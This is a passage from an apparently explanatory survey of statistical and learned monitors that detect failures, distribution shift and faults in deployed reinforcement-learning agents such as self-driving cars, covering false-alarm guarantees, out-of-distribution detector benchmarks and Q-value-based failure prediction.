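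BFAR applies the same threshold at every check. Some methods for clinical trials are strict at the early checks and save most of the allowed error for the end, when nearly all the data are in. Greenberg and Mannor reject this approach because a deployed agent has no planned end. The p-values also come from resampling, and with 1,000 resamples the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Greenberg and Mannor warn that if more than 5% of the simulated runs reach that minimum, the threshold equals it and the monitor can never raise an alarm. Their code stops with a warning when this happens, and more resampling or a looser limit fixes the problem.

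Every test in all three tasks had a false alarm rate near 5% per run on unchanged episodes that BFAR had not seen. Each rate is based on 100 runs, in which a true rate of 5% could easily produce anything from 1 to 10 alarms, so the experiments confirm the method only roughly. Setting a threshold took around 30 minutes per environment and test on a single processor core, but this has to be done only once, before deployment, and the live checks take little compute.

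The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers only 50 episodes. Over 1,000 episodes the chance would be about 64%, and a fleet of 1,000 cars making ten trips a day each would get about ten false alarms daily. BFAR also relies on episodes being independent. If trips on the same day share the same weather, the operator would have to resample whole days, and would need many more days of recorded data.

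### Betting that something has changed

A newer family of methods limits the chance that a monitor will ever raise a false alarm, however long it runs and however often anyone checks it. Statisticians call these tests anytime-valid because the guarantee holds at every stopping time, a moment chosen using only the data seen so far. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021, *Retrain or not retrain*) describe one version, the conformal test martingale, as a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

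The monitor gives each new observation a score, for example a trip's total reward, and ranks that score among all the scores so far. The p-value, p, is roughly the share of scores that are lower. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. A simple bet on falling rewards multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p after each observation, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Over evenly spread p-values, the average multiplier is 1.

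A gambler cannot expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the capital had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, a gambler who started with 1 and always stopped at 100 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. More generally, the chance that the capital ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*, a result known as Ville's inequality. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. After a real decline that keeps the p-values near 0.1, the capital passes 100 in 14 observations.

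That speed depends on the decline starting early. Vovk and colleagues point out that the capital shrinks while nothing changes, and the gambler must win back the loss before an alarm is possible. If the capital has sunk to 0.01, reaching 100 takes 28 such observations instead of 14. Slow declines are also harder to detect because each new score joins the ranking, so poor rewards gradually come to look normal and the capital may stop growing before it reaches the threshold. For worn brakes, a fixed reference dataset is probably a safer comparison than a record that keeps adding recent trips.

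The choice of score affects the delay far more than the betting does. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wine, then switched the data to red wine. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was a neural network's signed error. It was 720 when the score was another model's absolute error, and at least a quarter of those runs raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes the same point about deployed AI systems and proposes adapting the measurement as data arrive, which betting methods allow without losing the guarantee.

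### Starting a new bet at every step

To stop the capital from fading, a monitor can start a new bet at every step. Shin and colleagues build their e-detectors this way. The building block is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time as long as nothing has changed. One version of the e-detector adds up all the bets started so far:

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

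Here L_n is the latest multiplier, and the added 1 is the stake for the newest bet. Raising an alarm at a threshold of *A* guarantees an average run length of at least *A*. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, since a false alarm will usually happen eventually. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within *m* steps is at most *m*/*A*. Keeping that chance to 5% over 2,000 checks would take a threshold of 40,000.

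Shin and colleagues show that a lifetime limit on false alarms is still possible if the stakes add up to no more than 1. Later bets must then start small, so the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before it. A fault in a car's fifth year would take longer to find than the same fault in its first month.

E-detectors don't require independent or identically distributed data. Shin and colleagues followed the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80. They defined poor form as an average margin of −1 or lower and looked for a rise to an average above 1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. An operator could define acceptable driving as an expected reward above some limit. The expected reward would have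 to stay above that limit on rainy days too, because this version of the method requires it to be acceptable given everything that has already happened.

Detecting a change need not take much longer than with older methods. In simulations, *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found average delays not significantly longer than for optimal detectors with full knowledge of the change. In *Who Drifted*, an e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected an artificial shift after 120 observations, compared with 295 for a calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a classical change detector.

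### Deployed models and agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting idea to language-model agents that solve problems in several steps. A separate model, the verifier, scores every step. *E-valuator* estimates from recorded runs how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, *E-valuator* could raise an alarm when the ratio reached 1/α. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the method sets the threshold from the highest value the ratio reaches in each successful calibration run, much as BFAR uses the smallest p-value.

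On a question-answering test with a false alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Raising an alarm whenever the verifier's own score fell below 0.4 flagged 84% of the failures but also 60% of the successes. A 40% limit may be tolerable when a false alarm only cancels a calculation, but not when it stops a car. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit would require at least 116 recorded successes before the monitor could raise any alarm.

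Robot researchers have adopted similar limits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) bounds the false alarm rate over a whole attempt at a task. The bound assumes that new attempts are exchangeable with the calibration attempts, which may not be true for unfamiliar tasks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned function meant to show that a robot will stay safe. Its bound also covers a whole episode, and a designer can reserve most of the permitted false alarm probability for later steps.

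A very sensitive monitor will eventually detect differences too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes that a model learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm against that one model carries little information. It proposes a monitor that tests a set of plausible models and is meant to raise an alarm only when the real environment lies outside the set. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values to test claims other than the basic assumption of exchangeability.

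The assumption matters a great deal in practice. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal test martingale to control a small filter that corrected the forecasts of frozen models. The limit on false alarms was 5%, or about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated real data, but all 135 raised an alarm. On artificial exchangeable data, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Genuine changes in the real data may explain some of the alarms, but the complete system also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift.

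Some of this came from their setup, in which the filter kept learning while the monitor altered it. A frozen policy avoids that loop. Each measurement also shared 95 of its 96 values with the next. But rewards from consecutive moments of a car trip depend on each other too, so an operator shouldn't feed them into a conformal martingale one by one. Han and Qu recommend running the exact monitor to be deployed on exchangeable artificial data, and reporting how often it fires on clean data. If the agent has a reference dataset, an operator could run a similar check by replaying held-out healthy days.

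### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes between testing whether a stream of data still follows its earlier pattern and testing whether a single observation is unusual. A monitor meant to predict a crash must run a test of the second kind at every moment, and nearly all of those moments are safe.

Suppose a monitor divides driving into ten-second windows, and 1 window in 10,000 comes just before a failure. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those windows and in 1% of the others. In a million windows, 100 come just before a failure, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 999,900 windows produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.9% of the 10,089 alarms are correct, and there is a false alarm about every 17 minutes of driving.

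This monitor would do very well on a benchmark. Its AUROC is about 0.95, and if half the test cases ended in failure, 99% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct on the road, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% without it missing any more failures. Published AUROC values are therefore little help in predicting how passengers would experience the alarms unless the failure rate in real use is also known.

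Combining signals can help, depending on the rule for combining them and on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. The table assumes the same million windows and the error rates above for each monitor. Rows with two monitors also assume that they catch failures independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
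| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either of two, with independent errors | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both, with half of each one's false alarms shared | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Requiring both monitors to agree helps much only if they make mistakes for different reasons. Two monitors that read the same camera may both raise a false alarm in low sun, which removes most of the benefit. A camera-based monitor and one that tracks how the car responds to its brakes are a better pair.

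Raising an alarm when any one monitor does makes sense if the monitors look for different failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a detector for erratic actions with one for robots that move smoothly but make no progress. The work reports a low overall false alarm rate but acknowledges that accepting an alarm from either detector could raise it. BFAR can keep the overall rate within a chosen limit by simulating all the tests together, as it did for the mixed reward test.

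A monitor can also raise an alarm only if its signal persists. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on successful episodes. For one robot policy, each frame spans ten steps of movement, so waiting for three can use up much of the time available to intervene when a failure develops quickly.

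Even an alarm that is usually wrong carries information. In the example, the chance of an imminent failure is normally 0.01% but rises to 0.9% after an alarm, about 90 times the normal level. If the response always worked, acting on every alarm would mean 111 needless responses for each failure prevented. That is acceptable if the response is to leave a larger gap to the car in front, but probably not if it is to stop on a motorway. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits missed warnings, accepting more false alarms in return, and lists responses ranging from hovering in place to calling for a human.

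An operator can respond mildly to weak evidence and more strongly as the evidence grows. A betting monitor suits this approach because Ville's inequality limits false alarms at every threshold. If the monitor's assumptions hold, capital of 10 could trigger an extra inspection with at most a 10% lifetime chance of a false alarm, and capital of 1,000 could take a car out of service with at most a 0.1% chance. However, the capital measures evidence that something has changed, and a car can change measurably without becoming more likely to crash.

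## Do unfamiliar inputs or surprising dynamics warn of failure?

When an agent has no reward to monitor, engineers can use out-of-distribution detection to check whether its situation still resembles those in its training data. In a self-driving car, for example, a dirty camera may produce unfamiliar images, and worn brakes may make the car slow less than expected. Engineers may be able to detect both problems without scoring the driving.

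Each detector described here gives every time step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers fit the detector only to recordings of normal operation, so they don't need examples of failures, which are rare and may not resemble future failures.

### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

Most of these detectors use one of four mechanisms: distance or density, reconstruction error, statistics over a time window, or the error of a model that predicts what happens next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares examples of all four, and the formulas below follow that paper.

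The simplest approach is to measure how far an observation lies from the recorded ones. The Mahalanobis distance allows for how widely each measurement varies and for how measurements vary together. If μ is the mean of the recorded observations and Σ their covariance matrix, the score of an observation *x* is

(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where the small term λI only keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose a car leaves more room at higher speeds, so that its speed and its gap to the vehicle in front have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the score is about 2.4. If the speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the gap 1.5 below, the score is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

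The Mahalanobis distance works best when the recorded data form a single oval cloud. Kernel density estimation can follow other shapes. It places a small bump over each of the *n* recorded observations and adds up their heights at the new one:

p(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (n·h^d)

Here *K* is the shape of the bump, *h* is its width and *d* is the number of measurements in an observation. The score is −log p(x), which is high wherever recordings are sparse. The method gets worse as *d* grows, because a fixed number of recordings covers less of the possible range.

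Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. For an observation *x*, the error is ‖x − g(f(x))‖², where *f* is the compressing half of the network and *g* is the rebuilding half. A network trained on normal data usually rebuilds normal observations well and strange ones badly, but a flexible network may rebuild some strange ones well too. Some driving monitors in a later section use autoencoders on camera images.

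Some faults only show over several steps. A speed sensor that freezes at 12 metres per second keeps producing ordinary readings, but a real car's speed is never perfectly constant. A time-window detector takes the last *L* observations, computes statistics such as their mean, variance and slope, and scores the result:

z_t = D(φ(x_{t−L+1}, …, x_t))

where φ computes the statistics and *D* measures how far they are from their normal values. With the frozen sensor, the variance drops to zero and the score rises.

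None of the formulas so far needs the agent's actions. A dynamics model uses them to predict the next state, meaning the measurements that describe the agent and its surroundings one step later. The score is the size of the error:

z_t = ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes firmly. A model trained on good brakes predicts that its speed will be 14.4 after a tenth of a second, but with worn brakes it is 14.6. Both are ordinary speeds, so a density detector would not flag 14.6, even though it is too fast after that braking command.

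### Why disagreement is a sign of unfamiliarity

A neural network produces a prediction for any input, and nothing in the prediction reveals whether it is a guess. Ensembles help to expose the guesses. An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, usually with different random samples of the same data. Where data are plentiful, training pulls all the networks towards the same answer. Where there are none, nothing corrects the differences between them, so their predictions spread out. If *M* networks predict ŝ₁ to ŝ_M, with average s̄, their disagreement is

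(‖ŝ₁ − s̄‖² + … + ‖ŝ_M − s̄‖²) / M

Suppose five networks have learned from dry roads to predict how much speed a car loses in a tenth of a second of firm braking. On another dry road, they predict 0.60, 0.61, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.60 metres per second, and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.00004. On an icy road, they predict 0.60, 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.40, and their disagreement rises to 0.023, more than 500 times as much.

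However, this calculation leaves out what the car actually does. If the brakes wear out and the road is dry, all five networks still predict about 0.60, so their disagreement stays close to zero even though the car loses only 0.40.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined an ensemble with prediction error to close this gap. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), has five networks. Each one predicts a range of possible next states, as a normal distribution, to allow for ordinary randomness. PEDM draws 200 guesses from each network and uses the error of the best one as its score:

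z_t = the smallest ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖² among the 1,000 guesses ŝ

A single accurate prediction is therefore enough for a step to count as normal. Haider and colleagues found that using the smallest error worked better than using the mean, median or largest error. They also tried scoring each step by the spread of the predictions. On four simulated control tasks with severe disturbances, the spread gave an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the smallest error. They attribute this gap to the networks often making similar mistakes with high confidence.

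### How the tests developed

Until 2021, researchers had many detectors of unfamiliar inputs for image classifiers but no established way to test them on reinforcement learning agents. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the gravity, masses and forces in two balancing tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They kept only the altered versions in which the trained agent failed. One detector, an ensemble, reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, was four times its usual length. In the pendulum task, the ensemble's best AUROC on any version was 0.619.

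In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built a larger benchmark with seven tasks, four sensor faults and four changes to the physics. They avoided faults that made the agent fall or crash straight away, because they wanted to detect trouble before a disaster. Their ensembles predicted observations 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Predicting further ahead can help with slow drift, because small errors have time to add up. But a monitor that checks a prediction made 20 steps earlier can't respond to a change for at least 20 steps.

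Haider and colleagues argued that tests based on sensor noise were not enough, and focused on changes to how the world responds to the agent. They altered body mass, applied outside forces, and scaled, shifted or added noise to the agent's actions. When the disturbances were severe, PEDM performed best or tied for best in all four tasks. In HalfCheetah, it tied with a simple method that measures the distance from each step to the most similar recorded steps.

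*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) proposed clearer terms for two kinds of anomaly. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a car's camera, changes what the agent observes but not the world itself. A semantic anomaly, such as ice on the road, changes how the world responds to the agent's actions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) still found no consensus on what out-of-distribution means for reinforcement learning agents.

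Nasvytis and colleagues also pointed out that a smudge causes the same error again and again, whereas most earlier tests used noise that was independent at every step. In their own tests, noise was present from the start, and partway through an episode each error began to depend on an earlier one:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

With φ at 0.95, each error is 95% of the previous one plus a new random part. PEDM's average AUROC on sensory anomalies of this type was 0.59, not much better than guessing.

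Their alternative is DEXTER, a detector that extracts a wide range of statistics for each measurement over the last 10 observations, including peaks, medians and correlations over time. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by splitting the data at random points and counting how many splits it takes to separate one example from the rest. Unusual examples usually need fewer splits. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 sensory settings.

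The two detectors complement each other somewhat. When Nasvytis and colleagues ran them on two of Haider's tasks, DEXTER ranked better in nine of the ten cases with minor faults, and PEDM in nine of the ten with severe faults. They attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe faults to its need for a longer window, but that doesn't explain why the detector generally did better on minor faults than on severe ones.

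The same experiment suggests that a detector can separate faulty from normal behavior well and still raise its alarm too late. Nasvytis and colleagues added a CUSUM rule to each detector to turn its scores into alarms. On Cartpole, PEDM detected severe faults within three steps on average. On Reacher, a robot arm task, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a strong outside force, but its average detection time was about 201 steps, so it hardly ever raised an alarm before the episode ended.

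### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench examines this problem more systematically. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test task. At each step the policy receives eight measurements, including position, velocity and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. It earned about 230 points per flight, enough to count as solving the task.

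The team froze the policy, fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, and then recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The team created five of the faults by editing the recordings after the flights, so the policy never reacted to them. The other four affected the spacecraft during flight.

Anomaly scores often rise towards the end of a flight even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can appear to recognise a fault when its score only reflects the passage of time. To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a flight without the fault. This correction reduced the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539 for Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly similar stretches of flight move apart.

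The next table gives the corrected averages over all nine faults. Delays are in steps, and a flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334. The last column shows how many normal steps each detector would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-window statistics | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
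| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| CUSUM on the measurements | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The dynamics model was best at distinguishing faulty steps from normal ones but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took four fifths of the available time on average, while time-window statistics took 49 steps. To catch 95% of faulty steps, even these two methods would flag more than a third of normal ones, which would make them useless in a car without further filtering.

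The averages hide large differences between faults:

| Fault | Applied | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in every reading | After flight | 0.999, time window | 0 | 0 |
| Readings that drop to zero | After flight | 0.998, time window | 1 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | After flight | 0.999, time window | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | After flight | 0.997, density | 0 | 0 |
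| Engine command stuck | In flight | 0.919, density | 45 | 32 |
| Exaggerated movement | In flight | 0.927, dynamics model | 297 | 27 |
| Movement that slowly becomes exaggerated | In flight | 0.869, dynamics model | 326 | 81 |
| Readings up to 10 steps late | After flight | 0.697, dynamics model | 323 | 73 |
| Exaggerated movement when the main engine fires | In flight | 0.636, dynamics model | 334 | 146 |

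Corrupted readings are easy to detect, but delayed readings are much harder because each one is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier. The hardest fault to detect affected the spacecraft only when the policy commanded the main engine. The dynamics model had an AUROC of only 0.636 on this fault and raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights, even though it uses the command as an input, which should have given it an advantage.

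The size of a fault affects how easily it is detected as much as its type does. When the fault made every movement 15% larger than normal, the dynamics model's AUROC was 0.608. It rose to 0.826 when movements were 60% larger and to 0.927 when they were 120% larger. Gradual brake wear would produce small changes for a long time, so a detector that judges one step at a time would probably detect it late.

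### Why the best ranking gave the slowest alarm

Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench raise an alarm when their score exceeds a high percentile of normal scores. The dynamics model raises one only when its score exceeds the highest score in a separate set of normal recordings. This strict rule delays the alarm but doesn't change the AUROC.

A dynamics model's error might usually be about 1 in normal flight but jump to 20 when a leg touches the ground. If a fault raises the usual error to 3, almost every faulty step scores above the normal step at the same time, and the AUROC is close to 1. But an alarm with a threshold of 20 will not sound until something pushes the error far above 3.

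Haider and colleagues had already noticed a related weakness, which is that collecting more normal data makes the alarm less sensitive. A longer recording of normal behaviour contains more rare peaks, so its highest score tends to be higher. If the scores were independent, a new normal score would exceed the highest of 1,000 recorded ones about 0.1% of the time, and the highest of 5,000 about 0.02% of the time.

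The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty steps caught. In Cartpole, where episodes last 200 steps, using the highest normal score as the alarm threshold gave an F1 of 0.92, while using the average normal score gave 0.62. In HalfCheetah, where episodes last 1,000 steps, the highest score gave only 0.60 and the average gave 0.83, so neither threshold worked well in both tasks.

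A short delay can also be misleading. If a detector's scores are random and 1% of them trigger an alarm, it will raise one about 100 steps after any fault by chance. Chance probably explains some of the shortest delays in the table. For delayed readings, time-window statistics raised an alarm after 73 steps, but their AUROC was 0.533. For the fault that depends on the main engine, CUSUM took 146 steps with an AUROC of 0.470, which is worse than guessing.

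The result for exaggerated movement is more convincing. Time-window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899, almost as high as the dynamics model's 0.927, and detected the fault 270 steps sooner. Here too, the two detectors used different threshold rules, so a fair comparison would set both to the same false alarm rate per flight before measuring the delay, for example by replaying normal flights as Greenberg and Mannor do. The dynamics model would then very likely detect the fault much sooner, though OOD-RL-Bench doesn't show by how much.

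### What one spacecraft can show

OOD-RL-Bench makes a good case that a detector can rank well and still raise its alarm too late, and that scores which drift over time can make a poor detector look excellent. It can't establish which detector is best in general, because it uses one small task, LunarLander, which has eight clean measurements, no images and no other traffic. Its 20 flights from one policy are also weak evidence of how another policy would behave.

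In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. They set the strength of each fault before running any detectors, so that the choice couldn't favour any of them. The table shows the AUROC of six detectors on three of the tasks, and each one's average over all six tasks.

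| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Humanoid | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI (new) | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.905 |
| Time-window statistics | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.974 | 0.898 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.959 | 0.827 |
| Kernel density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.666 | 0.715 |

PEDM ranked well fairly consistently across tasks, but the results for simpler detectors varied widely. Time-window statistics beat PEDM on LunarLander but did far worse on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. The Mahalanobis distance was weak on Acrobot and strong on Humanoid. An operator therefore can't choose a detector from published averages and has to test it on the agent it will monitor.

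These averages cover only the four faults that the team could apply consistently in every task: random sensor error, missing readings, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator. Three of these are edits to a recording. Delayed readings and the action-dependent fault, the two hardest in the first experiment, were left out because they failed the team's checks in four of the six tasks, so the higher scores in the second experiment partly reflect easier faults.

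The new detector, ACTI, scores how likely each step is under two models, one that predicts forwards and one that predicts backwards. It compares the score with the normal range for that moment of the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The backward model added nothing useful, and Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving it out. At a medium fault strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040, about four times the gain from including the agent's actions. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining evidence over time, which an operator could do with almost any detector.

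### When unfamiliar doesn't mean failing

None of these scores measures how well the agent is doing, because an agent may cope with an unfamiliar situation or fail in a familiar one.

Haider and colleagues' Cartpole agent coped well with severe disturbances. Its policy corrected for them, so its reward fell by only 2%, but PEDM still detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. On Acrobot, PEDM detected a slowly drifting sensor with an AUROC of 1.00, although the agent scored −80, close to its usual −81. Stopping either agent because of these detections would have interrupted one that was working well.

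The same type of fault may harm one agent and leave another unaffected. In Danesh and Fern's tests, a drifting sensor lowered their Acrobot agent's score from −78.7 to −99.2. Haider and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier detection results, so the setups may have differed. Still, a detector that only compares observations with recordings can't show how well a particular policy will handle the difference.

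Even normal behaviour can look unfamiliar. In Cartpole and the robot task Pusher, each episode starts with a short phase in which the machine moves into a stable position. This phase makes up little of the recorded data, so density detectors gave it higher anomaly scores than minor faults later on. Several of these detectors had an AUROC below 0.3, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Agents also fail in familiar situations. In the Fail2Drive experiment, the driving model SimLingo made many mistakes even on the standard routes. A model might have trained on thousands of turns across oncoming traffic and still misjudge one. The camera image, the speeds and the car's response to its controls would all be ordinary, so probably none of the detectors in this section would raise an alarm.

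The published benchmarks can't show how common such cases are, because their designers chose faults that affect the agent. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors only where the agent failed. Haider and colleagues chose severe disturbances that visibly influenced the policy. Unfamiliarity and poor performance therefore occur together more often in these tests than they might on a real road.

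Defenders of the approach accept much of this. Haider and colleagues write that detection does not guarantee that an agent will perform well on familiar data, and that it is useful only with a suitable fallback. They also argue that the faults their detector, PEDM, misses are mostly harmless. When they changed settings by about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, but the agents lost no more than 1% of their reward. As they increased an outside force on the Reacher arm, the reward fell and detection improved, and detection was already very good when the loss was small.

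This answer is reasonable for short episodes but less convincing for a machine that runs for years. Nasvytis and colleagues warn that a slight disturbance can strain a robot and cause significant damage if it lasts long enough, even though no single step looks serious.

A better defence of this type of alarm is that it warns that the evidence for an agent's safety may no longer apply. Danesh and Fern observe that if an agent's experience in use follows the same distribution as in testing, its performance should be similar. Suppose a car failed on 1 in 10,000 test trips. While conditions stay the same, the operator can expect about that rate, although no detector will identify which trip will fail. Once conditions change, the figure no longer applies, and the true rate could be higher or lower. An alarm is therefore a good reason to slow down, inspect the car or test it under the new conditions,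 but it is only weak evidence that the car will crash in the next few seconds.

Engineers with a simulator can tie the alarm more closely to performance, but only for the faults they simulate. They can increase a fault in small steps and record both the anomaly score and the reward, as Haider and colleagues did with the Reacher arm. They can then set the threshold near the score at which the reward starts to fall, rather than at the highest normal score.

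## Can the agent's own estimates predict its failures?

Many reinforcement learning agents already predict how well they will do. An agent trained by Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates a Q-value, or expected total future reward, for each available action and picks the action with the highest Q-value. A car approaching a slow lorry might have Q-values of 8.2 for braking, 8.0 for changing lane and 3.1 for keeping its speed, so it brakes.

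A good forecast of future reward should fall as soon as a collision becomes likely, so a monitor could use it to detect the danger before the collision happens and the agent receives the penalty.

### What the values might reveal

A falling forecast is the most obvious warning sign, but it can have harmless causes. A delivery robot near the end of its round has little reward left to earn, so its Q-values drop even when all is well. A monitor can allow for this by comparing each forecast with what follows it:

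δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q_t

Here Q_t is the Q-value of the action taken, r_t is the reward that followed, V_{t+1} is the highest Q-value at the next step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the forecasts are accurate, δ averages zero. Suppose the car brakes with a forecast of 8.2, earns 0.5, and the highest Q-value at the next step is 5.0. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0.5 + 4.5 − 8.2 = −3.2. A long run of negative values means that braking keeps turning out worse than forecast, as it would with worn brakes. The calculation needs a reward at every step, which a car on the road may not have.

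A small gap between the estimated values of the best two actions usually means that the choice doesn't matter, as on an empty road where either lane will do, but it might also mean that the agent has no clear answer. In an emergency the gap may be wide, because one action avoids the crash and the others don't. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without also looking at how high the values are.

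Some agents predict a range of future rewards instead of a single average. An action that always earns 10 has the same average as one that earns 12 nine times in ten and −8 otherwise, but only the second has a wide spread, which is a sign of a possible accident. The spread reflects risks the agent met in training, so it can be narrow and wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Some monitors therefore compare the predictions of an ensemble of networks instead.

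### Why a forecast can be confidently wrong

Q-learning updates each forecast using the highest forecast for the next step, which tends to make its forecasts too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal chance. The higher estimate is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 in the other, so the number used in the update averages 5.5.

These overestimates tend to shrink during training, because the agent tries the overrated action and gets less reward than it predicted. In situations the agent never encountered in training, nothing corrects the estimate, and the policy still prefers the action whose value is most overestimated. A self-driving car might have a high Q-value for a sharp swerve on ice simply because it never tried one in training.

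Wear can also make a forecast wrong. If worn brakes don't show in the observation, the forecast for braking stays at 8.2 until the car is already too close to the lorry.

### SMARLA: learning which values come before an accident

Since no single rule separates dangerous values from harmless ones, a monitor can learn the difference from examples. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a monitor that does this in five steps:

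1. Run the trained agent from random starting points, record its Q-values, and label each episode safe or unsafe.
2. Group similar situations. Divide every Q-value by a chosen width *d* and round up. Two situations belong together if the results match for every action.
3. Describe each episode by a list of ones and zeros showing which groups it visited.
4. Train a random forest on these lists. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the episodes, and the average of their outputs is the estimated probability of a safety violation.
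5. In use, update the list at every step and recalculate the probability.

For example, suppose the width is 0.2 and the agent has two actions. Q-values of 3.05 and 2.91 become 16 and 15, as do Q-values of 3.15 and 2.98, so the monitor treats the two situations as the same. Q-values of 3.25 and 2.98 become 17 and 15, so that situation belongs to a different group. In the team's driving task, this method reduced 115,730 recorded situations to 136 groups.

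The monitor also calculates a confidence interval from the disagreement between trees:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the trees) / √(number of trees)

It raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. If 100 trees average 46% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the upper end is 51.9% and the alarm sounds. With 400 trees and the same figures, the upper end is 48.9% and there is no alarm. Adding trees narrows the interval without adding evidence about the real risk, because the interval measures how precisely the forest's average is known.

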